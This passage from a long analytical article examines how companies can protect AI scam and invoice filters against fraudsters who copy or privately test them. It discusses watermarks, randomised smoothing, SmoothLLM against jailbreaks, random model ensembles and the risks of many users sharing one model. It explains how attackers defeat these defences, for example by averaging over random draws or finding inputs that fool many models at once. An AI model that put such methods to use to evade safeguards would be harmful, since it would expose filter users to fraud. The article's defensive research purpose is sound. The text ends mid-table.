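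| Defence | SeqKD (trains on full answers) | SODA (learns to prefer the target's answers to its own) | QEDKS (generates questions and follow-ups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | −0.8 / −0.025 | +0.6 / −0.002 | −3.5 / −0.216 |
| DOGe | −1.1 / −0.023 | −0.2 / 0.000 | +0.4 / +0.038 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 / −0.005 | −0.6 / −0.006 | −0.8 / −0.052 |

Only ADS against QEDKS made much difference. The SeqKD and SODA surrogates had little resemblance to the target to lose.

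*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine versions of simpler defences on another pair of models. The copier asked 10,000 questions and trained a surrogate on the answers without checking them. Paraphrasing the answers did not help. At the strongest setting, the surrogate solved 69.4% of a set of maths problems, compared with 67.8% without a defence. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered its maths score by only about one point and made it slightly worse at conversation.

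Giving the final answer without the reasoning was the only defence that worked well, and only for maths, where the surrogate's score fell to 31.4%. But honest customers lost more than the copier did, because the target's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6% when it didn't write out its reasoning.

A gatekeeper has even less room to alter its answers. It can make a score less precise, but as *D-ADD* points out, this gives almost no protection against a copier who needs only the decision. Changing the decision means passing a fake invoice or blocking a real one. A company might reasonably give false decisions to an account it suspects of testing the gatekeeper, as Juuti and colleagues suggest, but it would first need a detector that rarely flags honest customers.

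### Proving that someone made a copy

A company can also hide a statistical pattern in its model's choice of words. If a surrogate trained on those words picks up the pattern, the company can test for it and claim the surrogate is a copy.

In the October benchmark, these marks often didn't survive training. A mark called ADFP left no trace in the surrogates made with SeqKD and SODA, and almost none in the one made with QEDKS. The test for another mark, Radioactivity, gives a p-value, the probability of finding a pattern at least as strong by chance. For SODA, it was 0.03 when the surrogate had trained on unmarked answers and 0.18 when it had trained on marked ones, so the evidence for a mark was stronger in the unmarked case. For QEDKS, it was about 3 in 100 million in both cases, so the test would have wrongly reported a mark in the surrogate trained on unmarked answers.

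Liu and colleagues also tested DuFFin, which needs no hidden mark and compares how a suspect model and the target answer 508 questions. It usually scored the three surrogates lower than four models that had not learned from the target, when it should have scored them higher. Its AUC was 0.167, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Watermarks may improve, but they would suit chatbots more than gatekeepers, because a verdict of pass, block or ask leaves almost no room for a hidden pattern. The company also needs access to the suspect model to test it, and a fraudster has no reason to let anyone else use his surrogate.

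### Copies the attacker already has

None of these measures affects tests that a fraudster runs on a copy he already has, whether he trained it, downloaded it or took it from a phone. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an early proposal for detecting a series of tests, therefore says that a company must combine the detector with separate defences against attacks that transfer from other models.

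The company can make an existing copy less useful by updating the original gatekeeper, but only if the update changes which mistakes it makes. A new version with a lower average miss rate may still pass the invoice that the fraudster has prepared.

Suppose the fraudster has an exact copy and each monthly update corrects a random 30% of the mistakes that remain from the copied version. After n updates, the share of his successful drafts that still pass the real gatekeeper is about

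0.7ⁿ.

This gives the attacker a 70% chance of success after one month, 34% after three and 12% after six. With a six-month-old copy, his chance would still be about 120 times higher than if he sent untested invoices to a gatekeeper that misses 1 in 1,000. Such updates would take more than a year and a half to remove the advantage.

Update schedules range from minutes for Proofpoint's spam rules to years for some of the iPhone's message filters. Neither example shows how quickly attacks stop transferring. Attacks on a public model sometimes also work on a model developed from it, so a small update to a model may leave many of its old mistakes in place.

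Frequent updates to the gatekeeper also force a fraudster who trained a surrogate on its answers to collect new ones, which gives rate limits and detectors another chance to stop him. Updates help much less against a fraudster whose own subscription or phone receives them too.

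## Gatekeepers that behave unpredictably

A fraudster with an exact copy of a gatekeeper can predict its verdict on every invoice. If the company makes the verdicts partly random, an invoice that passes the copy might still fail at the bookkeeper's gatekeeper. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, proposed randomising both the training and the use of spam filters and intrusion detectors, and reported that this made one standard method more robust.

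### The argument from game theory

Imagine a company with two screening rules and a fraudster with two fake invoices.

| | Invoice with a fake reply thread | Invoice with a fake discount |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Passes | Blocked |
| Rule B | Blocked | Passes |

If the company always uses rule A, a fraudster who can simulate it sends the fake thread and always succeeds. If the company switches to rule B, he switches to the fake discount. Neither side can settle on a choice, much as the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other in Dalvi and colleagues' game. But if the company tosses a coin to choose the rule for each email, either invoice has a 50% chance of passing, and the fraudster gains nothing from knowing both rules. Game theorists call this random choice a *mixed strategy*.

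The same reasoning applies to the threshold for blocking. A fraudster who knows that the gatekeeper blocks scores above 0.8 can stop improving an invoice when it scores 0.79. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) concludes that a defender should choose the threshold at random, with carefully chosen odds. This limits the loss that any attacker can cause, rational or not.

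Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues made a more general argument in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). In their game, the attacker makes small changes to inputs and is penalized slightly, either for each input he changes or for the size of the changes. They proved that in this game no fixed classifier is best against every attack, and that for any fixed classifier there is a random mixture of classifiers with a better worst case. The proof doesn't show how to find a good mixture. It also concerns the chance of an error on one attempt, but a fraudster can send the same invoice again.

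### Ten models and one invoice

A gatekeeper can randomly change each message before judging it, or pick one of several models at random for each message. Alternatively, the company can pick one model at random for each user and keep that choice secret.

Suppose the company has ten models and a fake invoice fools two of them. If the gatekeeper draws a model afresh for each message, the invoice passes with probability 0.2. If the fraudster sends it ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is

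1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

He doesn't even need to learn the result of each attempt, because he can send all ten regardless.

If each user has one secret, fixed model, resending the invoice gives the same result. Out of 1,000 users, about 200 would receive it and the rest never would. If a new model were drawn for each attempt, about 890 would receive it at least once in ten attempts.

A fraudster still has ways to attack a fixed choice. Five invoices that each fool a different two of the ten models would get one invoice past every user. If he can see the verdicts, he can also learn about the secret, and four pass-or-block answers could in principle be enough to identify which of the ten models is in use. The company can replace a leaked secret, but each replacement gives an old invoice another 20% chance of passing. Secrecy may also matter less than it seems. Attackers often beat MELON, for example,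 without knowing its hidden task.

A gatekeeper that randomly picks a model for each message therefore needs to remember earlier messages and give a repeated one the same verdict. It also has to recognise near-copies, or an attacker could have another model picked by changing a comma. Feng and colleagues found, however, that attackers could adapt to detectors of near-copies. The memory must also cover all mail sent to the user, because a fraudster can write from several addresses.

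The company could instead run all ten models and follow the majority, which would always block the invoice that fools two. This takes ten times as much computation. An attacker with copies of all ten models would also know that an invoice that fools six of them is certain to pass the vote, whereas with a random draw it would pass 60% of the time.

### Adding noise to the input

The best-understood way of changing inputs at random is *randomised smoothing*. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) run an ordinary image classifier on many copies of a picture, each with different random noise. The smoothed classifier's output is the ordinary classifier's most common answer.

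They proved that this answer stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most common answer under that noise, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. A change of size 1 could turn a single pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on a 255-step scale.

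The table gives results for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The middle column is the share of pictures for which the classifier was right and could guarantee its answer.

| Size of change covered | Correct and guaranteed | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Smoothing's guarantee holds even if the attacker has an exact copy of the gatekeeper, because it covers every change within the radius, including any he could find by searching. Few other defences offer this. But the radius is small, and a fraudster can rewrite the whole invoice. Smoothing can also be the wrong goal for invoices, because replacing the bank account number in a real invoice is a tiny change that makes it fraudulent, and a gatekeeper that ignored tiny changes would pass both versions.

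The guarantee is also slow to calculate. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds. An answer without a guarantee took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1%. A gatekeeper could ask the user when the vote is too close, but Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can deliberately produce close votes, so the bookkeeper might get more questions than she would read.

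### SmoothLLM

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to jailbreaks of language models. They had noticed that the meaningless strings that Zou and colleagues' method produces are fragile. Changing 10% of a string's characters could reduce the attack success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM uses this fragility as follows:

1. It makes several copies of the incoming prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, at random.
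2. The language model answers every copy.
3. A checker decides which answers are harmful, and the majority decides the verdict.
4. The user receives one of the answers that agree with the majority.

The supporting theory assumes that an attack string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed, and always works otherwise. If α is the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack, the defence succeeds with N copies when at least half of them do:

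P(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. But if the attack survives most random changes, so that α is only 0.2, voting among ten copies succeeds just 3.3% of the time, which is worse than using one altered copy. A fake invoice with a few typing errors still reads like an invoice, so α is probably low for that kind of attack.

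In Robey and colleagues' own tests, the defence reduced the success rate of two attacks to nearly zero and resisted a version of the meaningless-string attack adapted to it. It also slightly reduced ordinary performance. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), however, describes random character changes as only moderately effective against jailbreaks in natural language, and says they reduce ordinary performance too much for the protection they give.

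Later designs therefore rewrite, summarise or translate each copy instead. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, still lists both versions among the standard defences. A summary may remove a strange string or a hidden instruction, but a good summary of a fake invoice will still include the request for payment.

### Attackers who optimise for the average

Random verdicts make an attacker's search harder, because a change to a message may seem to help only through luck. But the attacker can test each change under many random draws and keep the ones that help on average. Similarly, a fraudster with all ten models would look for an invoice that fools eight or nine of them. The 20% in the earlier example is therefore the chance that one particular invoice succeeds, and the fraudster may be able to find one that works more often.

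*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven seemed strong because they made the gradient hard to calculate or follow, in some cases through randomness. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The attacker knew everything about each defence except the random draws.

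One defence randomly resized each picture and added a random border. Under its designers' strongest attack, the classifier still labelled 32.8% of pictures correctly. The designers had called a search over many more random draws computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues managed it by averaging over random draws, and accuracy fell to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten trials, so success did not depend on a lucky draw.

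Attackers often don't need to average. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) re-examined five random defences that earlier attackers had beaten by averaging. Ordinary attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time when they used smaller steps or more of them. Against the resizing defence, the ordinary attack needed 200 gradient calculations instead of 30,000.

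Gao and colleagues also found that random changes to the input protect a model only if they affect its verdicts, which means they affect its verdicts on honest inputs too. Designers usually solve this by training the model to ignore the changes or by taking a vote over several runs. In a simple mathematical setting, Gao and colleagues proved that the protection shrinks as the model learns to ignore the changes, and that it disappears with a perfect vote.

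Smoothing apparently helps because it combines several judgements of similar inputs, which doesn't require unpredictability. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested three defences with their usual random noise and with noise that was the same every time. Smoothing with fixed noise was about as robust as smoothing with random noise once it combined around five noisy copies.

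Randomness did seem to help another defence, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up. With random noise, the classifier was right on 88% of attacked pictures, compared with only 67% with a single fixed pattern. But alternating between two fixed patterns raised this to 83%, and alternating among three worked as well as random noise. An attacker could easily simulate three fixed patterns, so these results are weak evidence for keeping the noise unpredictable.

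Lucas and colleagues also studied an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. They called the attacker's advantage the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. In their tests, repetition made random smoothing less accurate than the fixed version, even when each answer combined 100 noisy copies.

### Drawing from several models

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) found that defences that pick a model at random from a collection were easier to fool than a single model trained to resist attacks. Earlier tests had used an attack poorly suited to random choices. The defence that Pinot and colleagues had built to demonstrate their theory was among those that failed.

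A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when drawing from two models helps. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of invoices that an attacker could get past each model by altering them. Let d be the share for which he could fool either model, but never both with the same version. A random draw improves on the better model exactly when

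d > |r₁ − r₂|,

and the best odds are then 50:50, which give the attacker a success rate of (r₁ + r₂ − d) / 2.

If the attacker can fool each model with 60% of invoices and d is 40%, choosing between the models at random reduces his success rate to 40%. If he can always fool the second model and d is 30%, choosing at random gives him a 65% success rate, compared with 60% against the first model alone, so the company should use only the first model. Pinot and colleagues' defence had a similar problem, because an attacker could always fool one of its two models.

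Using several equally vulnerable models can at best divide the attacker's success rate by the number of models. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five models together to have different weaknesses, and the share of small photographs misclassified under attack fell from 58% to 53%. It could have fallen to about 12% if the five had been equally vulnerable and shared no weaknesses. The main obstacle is that attacks on one model often work on another.

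Using one model drawn at random from four worked about as well as combining the answers of four models trained by a rival method, and took a quarter of the computation. Storing four models still takes four times the memory of storing one, which matters more on a phone than on a server.

The evidence is thinner for language models. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey, describes a 2023 defence that chose at random among several language models and reduced the attack success rate from 37.5% to 0%. That result came from a fixed set of attacks, so it is little evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who prepares for all the models. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes the broader idea of a *moving target defence*, which periodically changes a model's settings or the environment it runs in. Nobody appears to have published a test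 of rotating guard models against an adaptive attacker in 2025 or 2026.

Related work suggests that a company can't assume the models are interchangeable. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a safety-critical control room. In one configuration, adding a full set of guardrails lowered the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it by 9.8 points when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. A company that rotated models behind one set of guardrails could therefore make some messages safer and others more dangerous.

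*DiffuGuard* (2025) studied random choices within individual diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly filling in blanked-out words. More randomness in choosing which words to blank out again made all four models tested safer but worsened their writing.

### A different model for each user

In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker in almost exactly the same position as the fraudster who subscribes. The attacker buys a product, looks for inputs that fool his own copy, and tries them on another customer's. If the copies were identical, every input that fooled his would also fool the other customer's.

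Researchers gave customers different copies of a model in two ways. The first was to train each copy separately, with different random choices. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) had already found that networks with the same design, training and accuracy have different weak spots if they start from different random numbers. The second was to add a small component, unique to each copy, to a shared model. This component draws an attacker's search towards mistakes that only that copy makes.

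The table gives the range of transfer rates over three attacks.

| How the copies differed | Small photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5–27.0% | 5.4–7.8% |
| Added component | 2.5–9.2% | 0.5–8.4% |
| Both | 2.5–5.3% | 0.1–2.3% |

These are large reductions from 100%. Separate training took over an hour and 78 megabytes of storage for each copy, while the added component took two kilobytes and 0.4 milliseconds per picture. The component lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

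Attacks on any single copy still usually succeeded more than 94% of the time. The protection comes entirely from the fact that the attacker can't practise on the victim's copy, and it requires keeping the models' parameters hidden by running them on a server or in secure hardware. Even a 5% transfer rate would give the attacker much better odds than a blind attempt.

An attacker can also buy several subscriptions and look for inputs that fool all his copies. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) found that such inputs increasingly exploit the weaknesses of the original model, which all the copies share. An improved version of the added component kept attackers' success rate to about 15%, even when they combined many copies.

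A randomly generated component would make a good secret key, unlike the bookkeeper's personality. But these experiments used small changes to images, and nobody has shown that unique copies of a language model would classify a well-written fake invoice differently.

### What honest senders pay

Randomness affects real invoices as well as fake ones. Suppose two of the ten models wrongly block a supplier's monthly invoice. If the gatekeeper picks a model at random each time, it has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of blocking at least one of the year's twelve invoices. If each user has one fixed model instead, four out of five customers would never have the problem. The rest would have the invoice blocked every month, but they would soon notice and could tell their gatekeepers to accept that supplier.

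*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that a classifier used for critical decisions should always give the same input the same label, and describes how to turn a randomized classifier into a deterministic one with similar performance. A supplier whose invoice failed on Monday and passed unchanged on Tuesday could reasonably ask why, and saying that the gatekeeper drew a different model would be true but would hardly justify the decision. If the company records the model and random changes used, its staff can at least reproduce the decision and look for the mistake.

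Randomness also makes testing harder, because when an attack fails, the tester can't tell from one attempt whether the defence is effective or the random draw happened to stop the attack. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, partly because a fixed defence allows simpler and more thorough checks.

Defences that judge many altered copies also take longer. At the speed of the iPhone text filters that Agyemang and colleagues measured, checking 100 copies of a message one after another would take 1.3 to 5.2 seconds. With a large language model, each extra copy requires much more computation. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), which compared defences on safety, usefulness and computing demands, advises against computationally heavy methods that call the model in several rounds unless the application can tolerate the extra load.

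## When many users rely on one model

Most gatekeepers in use today are standard products, so a fraudster who finds an invoice that gets past the bookkeeper's gatekeeper may also get it past thousands of others. This is *shared-model risk*, the danger that one successful attack works on every user whose gatekeeper runs on the same model. Sharing a model makes gatekeepers fail at the same time and lets an attacker spread the effort of finding one attack over every user.

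### A million users

Suppose a million people have gatekeepers, and a scam campaign has a 1% chance of fooling each one. If the gatekeepers fail independently, the campaign fools about 10,000 users, give or take 100. If they all run on one model and judge the message the same way, there is a 99% chance that the campaign fools nobody and a 1% chance that it fools everybody. The average number of users fooled is still 10,000. An insurer would much prefer independent gatekeepers, but a fraudster who sends campaigns blindly does equally well on average against either kind.

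Private testing breaks this equality. A fraudster with an exact copy of the shared model can try campaigns on it until one passes, which takes about 100 attempts on average, then send only that one and fool all million users. If the gatekeepers were independent, a campaign that passed a copy of one would fool only about 1% of the others, or 10,000 users.

A lower miss rate mainly helps users of independent gatekeepers. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a campaign sent to a million of these users fools 1,000 instead of 10,000. If the million users share one model, the fraudster has to test more campaigns to find one that works, but that campaign still fools all of them.

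Real products fall between these extremes because each user has different contacts, rules and records. A company could also secretly divide its users among ten models. A campaign tested on one model would then be certain to fool only the 100,000 people who use it.

The cost of testing matters as much as the number of victims. Suppose each test costs a fraudster $10 in computing and effort, and he needs about 100 tests to find a campaign that works. Spread over a million users, the $1,000 total is a tenth of a cent each. If he had to repeat the search for each user, it would be worth attacking a company that might pay a $50,000 invoice, but not a person who might lose $100. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they target, from attacks that take work for each victim. When rewards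 grow faster than costs, Herley told Threatpost in *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, "you attack everyone as often as possible".

AI may weaken this protection by making it easy to tailor an attack to each gatekeeper. Separate models would still fail at different times, but attacking them one by one would take much less effort.

Shared failures can also happen without an attacker. If a faulty update made a popular gatekeeper block invoices from one accounting program, every customer using that gatekeeper would stop receiving those invoices on the same morning.

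### The argument over Windows

Security researchers have argued about this since at least the 1990s, comparing it to farming, where one disease can destroy the whole crop if every field contains the same variety of potato. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer says the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use "monoculture" in this sense, in 1997.

The best-known version of this argument is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), about Microsoft's dominance. Seven security experts wrote it, and it was published by an industry association that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. Windows then accounted for 94% of consumer operating software sold in the United States. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer could spread without having to guess much about each new target. Geer and colleagues pointed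 out that spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack that reaches all of them. They therefore wanted governments to ensure that no operating system ran on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry.

Limiting each model to 50% of users would do little against a fraudster who can test in private. If two models each served half of a million users, a campaign tested on one would still fool at least 500,000 people, and the fraudster could reach the rest by repeating the search on the other model.

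Critics of the 2003 paper objected mainly to the cost of diversity. In *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith compared companies to airlines, which standardise their fleets to make them cheaper to buy, operate and maintain, despite the risk that a design fault will ground one type of aircraft. Schneier (2010), who had helped write the original paper, came to agree with much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He thought that one system set up by experts was far more secure than two set up by people with less expertise, and that "two is little better than one". He also noted that computers running the same software still have different networks, settings and antivirus programs, which is why the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

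*Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) describes a debate in which Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, said that the Slammer worm had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet and still slowed the network. By his reasoning, diversity would help only if there were millions of operating systems. This objection applies differently to gatekeepers. A worm's traffic harms people whose computers it never infects, whereas a fake invoice mainly harms the company that pays it, so halving the number of people it fools roughly halves the damage.

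Schneier also objected that a network with several kinds of software is open to attacks on any of them. This is a problem inside a single company. If ten employees can approve payments and each has an independent gatekeeper with a 1% miss rate, a fraudulent invoice that the attacker hasn't tested has a 9.6% chance of reaching at least one of them when sent to all ten. If they share one gatekeeper, the chance is 1%. The objection doesn't apply to a million unrelated users with separate bank accounts, because nobody loses money when a stranger's gatekeeper makes a mistake.

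The strongest reply was that software can change during an attack. As ADTmag pointed out in *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004), a farmer with blighted potatoes can only switch to turnips, but Microsoft's engineers could start on a repair while the Slammer worm was still spreading. However, Geer and colleagues had already noted that many owners hadn't installed the repair for the flaw Slammer used, though it was six months old when the worm struck. A gatekeeper that runs on the provider's servers largely avoids that problem.

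In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) proposed a compromise in which everyone runs the same software but a program makes each copy slightly different. The individually altered image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested follow the same idea.

### Shared decisions about people

Later work extended the argument from software flaws to software that makes decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two companies that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each company can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared one. If both use the shared ranking, the company that hires second gets that ranking's second choice and loses the benefit of an independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is some level of accuracy at which each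 company prefers the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if they used their own.

Bookkeepers don't compete for invoices, so this result doesn't apply directly to gatekeepers, but gatekeeper users face a related problem. Each person sensibly picks the product with the fewest misses, but every new customer makes that product more rewarding to attack, which raises the risk for existing customers too.

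Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often several decision-makers fail the same individual, compared with what one would expect by chance:

homogenisation = observed rate at which all fail / product of their separate failure rates

If two gatekeepers each miss 1% of scams and their errors are independent, both miss the same scam 0.01% of the time. If they share a model and always make the same decision, both miss 1% of scams. The ratio of their joint miss rate to the rate expected under independence is then 100, compared with 1 for independent gatekeepers.

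Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people more often. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Training only a small final layer led to more shared failures than adjusting the whole model. If the same is true of gatekeepers, two products built on one public model could differ quite a lot when each developer adjusts the whole model, but not when each trains only a small final layer.

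Shared false alarms could also hurt an honest supplier. If a shared model wrongly flags a small firm's invoices because of their layout, every customer using that gatekeeper will block them. Hedden and Raghavan doubt a similar argument about hiring software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they point out that the number of jobs stays the same whichever software companies use, so rejecting one applicant leaves a job open for another. This defence of shared software doesn't apply to email, because a gatekeeper can block every invoice from one supplier without accepting an extra one from anyone else.

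Sharing one model carries a different risk in fraud than in hiring. A fraudster who beats a shared gatekeeper can use the same message a million times, while a candidate who learns to beat a shared hiring test gets at most one job from it. Two studies reach more reassuring conclusions about monoculture, which are reasonable for hiring. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose, partly because a single algorithm may be easier to check for bias. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which studies another model of a hiring market, also finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

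### How often models make the same mistake

A user worried about shared-model risk can buy a gatekeeper from another supplier, but this helps only if the new model makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers and ratings of how well CVs matched job descriptions.

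| Data | Models | Items per model | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | The same, 60% of the time | 33% |
| CVs and jobs | 20 | 1,800 pairs | Errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for typical models from different companies | 0 |

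Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others on wrong answers about 5.5 points more often, so the most accurate models tended to make the most similar errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

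The leaderboard percentages don't apply directly to gatekeepers, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while a gatekeeper that should block an invoice can usually make only one mistake, passing it. The relevant measure for gatekeepers is how often two of them miss the same scam.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closer to measuring this. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 examples that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent opinions that a panel of k judges is worth:

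effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the examples. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such example would be expected. The best single model did about as well as the panel of nine. Similar calculations for human judges gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so people made more varied mistakes. Kohli deliberately included many examples on which people disagree, so the nine models may sometimes have shared a reasonable minority view. But the panel also gave only two effective votes in a separate test, where the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

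Averages over pairs of models can miss cases where all the models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. That is only 17 problems, and all the models would also appear wrong on any problem with a faulty answer key. Still, an attacker would look for inputs that make every model fail.

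Different models also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Some of the overlap must come from events that surprised everyone, but this is also true of human forecasters.

### What another supplier is worth

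Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether models from different families share fewer errors than models from the same family. They gave true and false claims to 15 open models from five families, and judged from each model's internal representations whether it accepted a claim. With one method of reading the representations, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within a family. With another method, it was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

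The benefit could be larger for gatekeepers, because they should make fewer mistakes than these models did. If two gatekeepers have the same miss rate m and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a scam is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

Dividing by m gives the share of scams passing one gatekeeper that also pass the other:

m + ρ(1 − m).

If each model misses 1% of scams, the chance that a second model misses a scam that fooled the first is 37% at a correlation of 0.36 and 27% at a correlation of 0.26. In the earlier example, a campaign tested on a copy of one supplier's model would fool all of that supplier's users. At the lower correlation, it would also fool about 270,000 of a million people who used a different family of model, compared with 10,000 if the two models' errors were independent. Nobody has measured these correlations for scams, and an attack tuned to one model's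 peculiarities may transfer to another model less often than an ordinary mistake does.

The share of false claims that both models accepted varied widely around the average, from 0.5% to 29% across Gorbett and colleagues' pairs. A company choosing a second gatekeeper should therefore test both products on the same scams instead of assuming that products from different makers will fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how varied a set of models is. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from one company.

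Models can also become more alike after release, when developers train them on answers from the same stronger model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many different attacks it takes to make every model in a group give a harmful answer. The table gives the average number before and after this training.

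| Group | Before | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Even before the training, five or six attacks were usually enough to defeat eight models. In a separate group of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's answers reduced this group measure of resistance by 15.0%, but reduced the average resistance of individual models by only 5.3%. A supplier that tested only its own model could easily overlook the change. The attacks relied on full access to every model, so an outsider would probably need more attacks.

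Customers often can't tell which models they depend on. Someone who replaces a Pixel phone with a Motorola may still rely on Google's scam detection. Sun and colleagues found that many app developers buy their models from the same suppliers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), applications that affect billions of people now depend on a small number of models, and even models developed separately may share weaknesses. There appear to be no reliable public figures for 2026 on how many people depend on each gatekeeper model.

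### What sharing does for the defence

A provider with a million users also learns from all their inboxes. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 recognises a campaign as fraud and reports it. By the same calculation as for the fraudster's 5,000 drafts, the provider has a 99.3% chance of receiving at least one report within 5,000 deliveries. It can then block the campaign for everyone who hasn't yet received it. A gatekeeper working alone can learn from a report only after its own user has seen the scam.

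A large provider can also afford expert staff, and it has enough traffic to use detectors that need large batches of queries. Ten small suppliers would each have to pay for their own team or go without one.

Some of these advantages don't require a shared model. Competing suppliers could share reports of fraudulent messages and bank accounts, and each could use them with its own model. A fix for a weakness specific to one model would be less useful to the others, but their users would also be less likely to need it.

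### Whether the fix arrives in time

Pooled defence outweighs the risk of sharing if the provider can notice and stop a campaign before it reaches too many people. When the fraudster has tested the campaign on an exact copy, the number of users it fools is roughly

users reached per hour × hours until the fix takes effect,

up to the total number of users. In the earlier example, the same campaign would fool about 10,000 people with independent gatekeepers, even if nobody stopped it. The shared gatekeeper does better only if its provider acts before the campaign reaches that many.

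| Users reached per hour | Time until the campaign fools 10,000 |
|---|---|
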